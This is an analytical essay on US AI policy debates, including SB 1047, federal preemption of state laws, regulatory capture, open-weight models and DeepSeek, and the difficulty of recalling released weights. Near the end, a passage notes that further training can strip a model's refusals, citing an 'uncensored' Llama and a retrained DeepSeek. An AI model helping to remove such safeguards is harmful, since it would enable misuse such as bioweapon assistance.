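Chau had written that paper with Ball and the lawyer Van Lindberg, along with a draft federal bill. As he explains in From the New World's *Making SB 1047 Illegal*, the bill would stop states from restricting AI research and publishing but let them make their own rules on fraud, deepfakes or the use of AI in medicine. It would also create a "rebuttable presumption" that the user is responsible when someone misuses a model. The developer would share the blame only if the user could show that the model had failed. This seems sensible for ordinary fraud, but if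 a terrorist used a model to cause a pandemic, the victims would be left to sue the terrorist, an idea Ball later joked about.

Ball makes a better case for preemption in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He argues that states can't see the national security side of AI, so they shouldn't decide its direction for the whole country. This would be a problem even if all state laws were consistent.

There is less evidence that state laws actually contradict each other. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count over 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, of which almost 150 became law, but these cover subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the few states considering rules for developers mostly wanted transparency, and that no state was close to setting national policy on its own. When the Justice Department asked about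 harmful state laws, Alliance for the Future gave two examples in *AFTF's Comment on State Laws Having Adverse Effects*. These were SB 1001, which makes some bots disclose that they are bots, and SB 942, which makes large AI companies help people identify AI-generated content. Both laws are Californian, so they hardly show that states contradict each other.

The laws on frontier models, the most capable at a given time, overlap in much the same way. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. A company that meets New York's deadline also meets California's, so it can comply with both, though the duplicate paperwork costs money.

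Colorado's law on AI discrimination was the strongest example of a sweeping state law. Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that the Justice Department joined the case against it in 2026, and a court blocked enforcement three days later. Colorado's lawmakers then advanced a narrower replacement, which counts slightly against Hanson's view that laws only get harder to change.

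Congress has found it difficult to preempt state AI laws. In a May 2025 letter, Alliance for the Future (2025) urged the Senate to accept a ten-year pause on new state AI laws, arguing that technology-neutral protections would survive. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a paper on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, objects that the pause's broad wording would also block lawsuits by people whom AI had injured or defrauded. If so, the pause would have weakened the existing law that Ball and Chau rely on. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the pause. LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that any future attempt at preemption would need to come with substantive federal rules.

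Republicans tried again with the defence bill that November. In December President Trump ordered officials to withhold some broadband funding over state AI laws, but by June 2026 that effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The draft, called the Great American AI Act, is by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would preempt state rules on model development for three years and leave general laws alone, according to WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation. Obernolte, who had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, was now proposing federal safety rules for the same kind of model.

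In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier safety but thinks the harm from its preemption would outweigh the good in the rest of it. He also describes a remarkable shift in the Trump administration's attitude since April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. As of July, Congress had not passed the bill, and the California and New York laws stood.

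### Gemini, Texas and political censorship

In February 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot began producing images of black Nazis and female popes, as Block and Reingold (2024) reported. Google withdrew the image generator within days, and its chief executive called the failure "completely unacceptable". Chau thinks government was partly to blame. In From the New World's *Google Gemini’s Woke Catechism*, he wrote that Google's technical report attributes "the composition of these groups" to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. A year later he made a much stronger claim, telling Rutt that the report describes Google as doing this to achieve the order's goals.

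*Gemini* (2023) ties Google's risk assessments to the company's AI Principles and its safety policies to its experience with earlier products. It also describes guidelines for giving neutral answers and for reducing bias so that content "reflects our global user base". Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, only five weeks before Google announced Gemini, though the image generator came later. Google probably had these aims before the order, and Chau hasn't shown that the order caused the images.

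Others have offered simpler explanations. UnHerd suggested that Google had overcorrected after earlier scandals, including one in 2015 when its photo app labelled a black couple as gorillas. Ben Thompson of Stratechery blamed fear of bad press.

Chau's wider worry about government purchasing is more reasonable. Biden's order stressed protection against discrimination, particularly in the government's own use of AI. Trump then issued "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets conditions for companies that sell AI to the government, according to Brookings' *Trump's Executive Orders Politicize AI*. Both presidents tried to influence what AI produces, and they didn't need a law against catastrophic risk to do so.

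Ball's January 2025 episode, "DEI Comes for AI in Texas", concerns a Republican legislator's bill on discrimination by AI systems. Ball considered the bill's compliance requirements especially burdensome, and AEI complained that its vague terms would let unelected officials define ethics in AI. Texas passed a much narrower version that June.

These objections don't apply to SB 1047. The Texas bill dealt with unfair decisions about people, while SB 1047 dealt with mass casualties and enormous damage and had no provisions on what a chatbot may say about race or sex. The two kinds of law also have different supporters. Ball told 80,000 Hours that the progressive AI ethics camp doesn't believe in very powerful AI, which is the main worry of the people behind SB 1047. In Hyperdimensional, he blames the Biden administration for stretching the term "AI safety" to cover a decade of technology ethics.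 Chau's argument depends on combining the two subjects, but these differences are a good reason to keep them separate.

### NIST and the "emergency powers" bill

Chau also told Rutt that the Biden administration was trying to create an AI regulator by the back door. He said the administration would use the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, to test models before release and, he implied, to demand that companies hold some back.

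Chau had a point about authority, since Congress had not formally authorized the AI Safety Institute inside NIST. But NIST doesn't regulate, which is why Ball, his co-author on preemption, wanted to keep the institute there. Ball also wanted to keep the order's reporting requirements for leading labs. He objected to NIST's voluntary guide to managing AI risk, which he called comically overbroad. States had begun to write the guide into their laws as a minimum standard, so it was slowly becoming compulsory. The government did block the release of Claude Fable in 2026, but that was under Trump, whose election Chau had welcomed as a chance to undo Biden's AI policy.

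The "emergency powers" claim is harder to check because Chau didn't name the bill. He said that organizations funded by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major EA donor, had proposed it. He probably meant the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a model bill that the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published in April 2024. It would have created a federal agency to license the most advanced AI, with power to halt dangerous work in an emergency. This would have given officials a great deal of control, but the bill was one group's draft. Chau offered Rutt no evidence that Moskovitz had paid for it.

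The funding claim has more support in the case of SB 1047. Alliance for the Future says that the Center for AI Safety, a group it links to Moskovitz and other EA donors, wrote and co-sponsored the bill. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* traces the bill to a conversation in which the blogger's ex-girlfriend explained AI risk to a state senator, who then began to think about how he could help. Both accounts could be true. SB 1047 contained no emergency powers of the kind Chau described, and it was to be enforced mainly through lawsuits by the attorney general.

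## The argument for open models, competition and wide use

In Chau's worst case, the economy depends on AI that about three people control. On The Jim Rutt Show in February 2025, he compared this to Saudi Arabia, where a small group owns the resource everyone else needs. He would rather have cheap AI that anyone can use and modify, and he thinks safety rules work against that by keeping small companies and open-weight models out of the market. He also believes AI tends towards competition, and that countries gain more from using it widely than from inventing it first.

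### Rules that protect large companies

Regulatory capture happens when rules intended to restrain established firms end up serving them. Licences are the usual example. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested a licensing agency to the US Senate in 2023, and Econlib explains why OpenAI might want one. The company could protect its profits by constantly improving ChatGPT, which is expensive, or it could let the government limit the number of competitors. Even a rule that treats every company alike can have this effect. If compliance costs $5 million a year, it takes 0.1% of revenue at a company with $5 billion in revenue and half at a start-up with $10 million.

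Andreessen said in 2023, "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel" (Fortune, 2023). He meant a market that nobody could enter without large numbers of lawyers and former officials.

Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation made the conservative version of the argument. Chau's notes for his April 2024 episode, "The Closing of American AI", link to Denton's *Compact* magazine essay on Big Tech's "power grab". Two months later, Denton criticized California's SB 1047 in the Heritage Foundation's *California's Gift to Big Tech* (2024), which also first appeared in *Compact*. He argued that the bill's reporting duties would crush developers with little money, and that a new state agency would have authority over companies of any size. He wanted lawmakers to regulate how people use a model instead of how powerful it is. His main evidence for openness was OpenAI's history. After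 the company released parts of GPT-2, outsiders used it to build a patent-claim generator and the game AI Dungeon. OpenAI later closed its models and partnered with Microsoft.

One objection is that SB 1047 applied only to the most expensive models, and a company that can spend $100 million on one training run can afford lawyers. The final version also dropped the agency that Denton feared, though it kept a supervisory board. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, which is hard to explain if it benefited them.

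The bill could have hurt small companies without regulating them directly. A start-up that builds on Meta's Llama doesn't train a $100 million model itself, but it needs Meta to keep releasing one for free. Meta might stop if it could be held liable for what other people do with Llama. According to a Wall Street Journal op-ed that a16z republished, big companies can safely praise open models because the rules will apply as soon as one becomes good enough to threaten them. How much the bill would have hurt small companies depends on whether courts would have held Meta responsible for other people's modifications, which was never tested because the bill was vetoed.

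Accusations of regulatory capture rarely come from neutral parties. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" (Fortune, 2025). The investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm has a stake in Anthropic, defended it as "one of the good guys". Investors can also capture policy by preventing rules as well as by writing them. *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026) describes a16z, which manages $90 billion, as a key adviser to White House officials and Republican congressional aides.

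Denton's former colleagues Dorsey and Swanson, who both work at the same Heritage centre, no longer agree on how policy should respond to distrust of Big Tech. In *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, Dorsey (2025) argues that overriding state laws without setting federal standards would let AI companies escape responsibility for the harm they cause. In *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, Swanson (2026) considers a partnership between government and "Big AI" the greatest threat and thinks competition is often the best regulation.

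### Andreessen's meetings in Washington

Andreessen's account of meetings with the Biden administration in the spring of 2024 is the most dramatic evidence for the argument. According to Inside Analysis, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the officials' plan was "two or three companies and we're just going to control them". In another interview that year, he said they had flatly told his firm not to fund AI start-ups. Chau repeated the story to Rutt, but added that not everyone had heard the same message, perhaps because they weren't in the room.

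TechCrunch (2024) pointed out that nobody knows whom Andreessen met or how those people remember the conversation. The administration's public measures were also much milder than the plan he described. According to TechCrunch, Altman, whose company would presumably have been one of the few companies chosen, said he had been in meetings with the administration and other companies but had heard nothing like that plan.

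Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes a different version from Andreessen's business partner, Ben Horowitz. He complained that the White House thought it knew that start-ups wouldn't matter and that only a few companies would be able to field big models. This was a forecast, and a common one in 2024. Chau had come close to it a year earlier, when he wrote that training the next generation of models might cost $30 billion. An official who expected only two or three companies to survive, and wanted the government to watch them closely, could easily have given an investor in start-ups the impression Andreessen describes.

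Ben Buchanan, the top AI adviser in Biden's White House, described a government with limited control over AI. On The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), he said that the Defense Department had paid for earlier breakthroughs such as nuclear weapons and GPS, but not for AI, so the government understood AI less well and had less power to shape it. Andreessen is still the only source for his claim of a settled plan, although an official who regrets having little power may want more.

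### Why Chau expects competition

Chau thinks people who fear an AI monopoly have learned the wrong lesson from social media. Each person who joins Facebook makes it more useful to the others and harder to replace. Rutt mentioned Metcalfe's law, under which a network's value grows with the square of its number of users. A network with ten times as many users is then worth 100 times as much in total, or ten times as much to each user. Rutt thinks an exponent of 1.5 is more realistic, which still makes the larger network about three times as valuable to each user. A newcomer has to overcome that gap to attract users.

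Chau argues that each new AI model makes the next one easier to build. One reason is distillation, in which a developer sends a leading model many questions and trains its own model on the answers so that it produces similar ones. The answers make unusually good training data because they show exactly the behaviour the developer wants. Competitors can also copy published methods, or learn from a product that something is possible and work out how to do it.

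Rutt compared this to the IBM PC. IBM let other companies copy its design, computers became cheap and interchangeable, and IBM eventually left the business. Chau liked the comparison and thought the same process could be bad for OpenAI but good for AI as a whole.

Chau's main example was DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. R1 is a version of V3 trained as a reasoning model, and it followed OpenAI's o1 by about four months. Chau noticed that the stock market reacted only to R1, although most of the savings came with V3.

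DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-V3* explains where some of them came from. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, for each token (a word or piece of a word). During training it learned to predict several tokens ahead instead of one, so it learned more from each passage. A compressed form of attention, the mechanism that relates each word to earlier ones, reduced the memory the model needed.

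The famous cost of $5.6 million comes from the same paper. It is the price of renting Nvidia H800 chips for the final training run, which took 2.788 million chip-hours at about $2 an hour. It leaves out salaries, data, earlier experiments and the extra training for R1, and it is far below what it would cost to buy the chips. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained on ChatGPT's outputs, which Chau said nobody had conclusively shown. If the allegation is true, OpenAI's investors paid for some of the work behind V3, and the $5.6 million leaves that out too.

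Even so, the final training run used little computing power. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations for each active parameter and token. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations, roughly a thirtieth of SB 1047's threshold. This weakens Denton's case, because the bill would not have covered a small company that trained as efficiently as DeepSeek. It is also a problem for the bill's supporters, because V3 performed about as well as the leading closed models of its day, yet a rule based on computing power would not have covered it.

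Chau said it was an overreaction to DeepSeek to conclude that the leaders had no advantage left. He expected the market to divide, with open models suiting businesses that want to customize a system, Google selling cheap, tightly managed AI to large organizations, and expensive reasoning models serving researchers. He also raised the worry that companies will spend too little on basic research if followers catch up at once. Somebody still has to pay for the stronger model that a distilled model learns from.

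*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, is more pessimistic about the market. It warns that the industry seems likely to become less competitive because the same few companies control computing power, data, models and the channels for reaching customers. Brookings (2026) makes much the same argument. Both are compatible with Chau's argument, which covers only the model. A start-up can download DeepSeek's weights for free and still have to rent computers from Amazon or Microsoft and sell its product through Google or Apple.

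Martin Casado's interview in September 2024 opened with the question of whether there will be an AI monopoly. The episode notes link to an essay in *The Economist* in which he and the computer scientist Ion Stoica called for keeping the code behind AI open. Casado also believes that each further jump in scale costs too much, which suggests a monopoly is unlikely, because a leader that can't afford the next jump gives followers time to catch up. But the same costs keep most followers from ever taking the lead. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest models, so there is competition at the frontier, but among very few companies.

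### Diffusion and the atomic bomb

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, whom Chau interviewed that November, argues that diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, matters more to a country's rise than dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits, which a familiar theory emphasizes. He makes this claim about technologies with very many uses, such as electricity, which raised productivity only as one industry after another reorganized around it. That took decades and many ordinary engineers.

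Ding's best-known case is the late nineteenth century. Germany led in chemicals, the glamorous new science-based industry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing. American colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers who could use these methods. He tells a similar story about the late twentieth century, when Japan excelled in consumer electronics and memory chips while the United States adopted computers more widely.

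Chau uses this kind of reasoning to argue against comparing AI to the atomic bomb. The first country with the bomb could, in principle, have used it to win before anyone else had one. He says AI is easier to copy, and a country with a slightly worse model can gain more than the leader by building products people want. Suppose one country's model succeeds on 95% of tasks and a tenth of its companies use it, while another's succeeds on 85% and half its companies use it. If the two economies are otherwise alike, the second country gets about four and a half times as much work done with AI.

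That works for office tasks, but in military use, a model that finds a flaw in an enemy's network a month before anyone else can do great damage with only a handful of users. Buchanan told Klein he wouldn't want to live in a world where China had much stronger AI for cyberattack and defence and the United States didn't. The bomb is still a poor comparison in such cases, but being first matters a great deal.

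Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes a stronger claim for the value of being first. Chau linked Amodei's January 2025 essay, "On DeepSeek and Export Controls", in the notes for his interview with Anjney Midha, according to Play Podcasts. Midha is hard to place in this dispute because he invested early in both Anthropic and Mistral, a French company known for its open models.

In his essay, Amodei argued that DeepSeek's savings were roughly what the industry should have expected, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls every year. He said companies spend such savings on building stronger models, so chips remain just as valuable. He thought AI that surpasses almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips. If export controls kept those chips from China, the United States and its allies could gain a lead, and AI that helps build better AI might then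 make the lead last.

Chau's argument about catching up implies that such a lead would soon shrink. He doesn't oppose all restrictions, though, and told Rutt that he would use trade and industrial policy against China while treating allies well. Ben Brooks pointed to a different problem on a Lawfare podcast, saying that cutting off chips or open models leaves a gap that China and others will fill.

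Amodei seems right about the value of chips. Suppose two countries both know about a new algorithm that makes every chip six times as productive. If one country has ten times as many chips, it still has ten times as much effective computing power. Publishing the algorithm removes the advantage of knowing it but leaves the difference in hardware, so the openness Chau recommends makes chip controls matter more.

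In a 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, before DeepSeek became famous, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem, but that bans on shipping advanced chips were. His remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that clever algorithms have made chips unimportant.

### The problem of recall

The main safety objection to open-weight models is that nobody can take them back. When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can fix a fault, ban a user or withdraw the model. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Fable in 2026 before the government allowed it back. If Anthropic had published the weights, every copy would have kept working without those safeguards.

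People can also remove the safeguards that a developer builds into a model. Two of the successes that came up in Chau's talk with Rutt are examples. Perplexity, an AI search company, retrained DeepSeek's model to answer questions about Tiananmen Square, and Nous Research released an "uncensored" Llama. Few people outside the Chinese government would object to Perplexity's change, but further training can also undo a model's refusal to help with a bioweapon, because both refusals come from training.

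Chau replies that dangerous information is already on Google. If a recipe for a toxin were enough to cause a disaster, he asks, why hasn't one happened? He also thinks critics confuse language models with the software that guides missiles, and that since 9/11 Americans have grown too ready to see their neighbours as potential terrorists.

The Google argument was fairly good for the models of 2023, which mostly repeated what was in their training data, but it is weaker now. Newer models can look at a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, or break into a computer, and a web page can't do either. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos model was too good at hacking for general release. Since the best open models trail the best closed ones by some months, anyone may be able to download a model that hacks about as well within a year or so.

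Openness also has a safety benefit. Denton argues in the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Shouldn’t Go the Way of Europe on AI* (2024) that openness lets the world's best researchers test and improve a model. Researchers can do this, and defenders of computer networks can also run the model. But releasing an improved version doesn't change the old copies, which an attacker can keep.

### Open models in late 2026

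The best open-weight models are Chinese. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them at a time, according to the newsletter TheWhiteBox. a16z estimates that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. a16z and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, also found that Chinese open models had as much as 30% of AI usage in some weeks of 2025. OpenRouter's customers try different models, so that number probably overstates the Chinese share among ordinary users. a16z has also invested in companies that would benefit from American support for open models. In *Ben Horowitz* (2026), Horowitz and colleagues discuss what they see as a growing push to restrict open models.

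Western companies publish weights too. OpenAI, which had kept its main models closed for years, released two open-weight models called gpt-oss in August 2025. Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models, and Mistral has published many models since 2023.

This leaves American regulators with less power over open models than either side assumed in 2024. A ban would stop OpenAI and Nvidia from publishing weights, but developers could still download models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. To limit the most capable open models, the US government would need China's cooperation, or chip controls tight enough to keep Chinese labs from training them.
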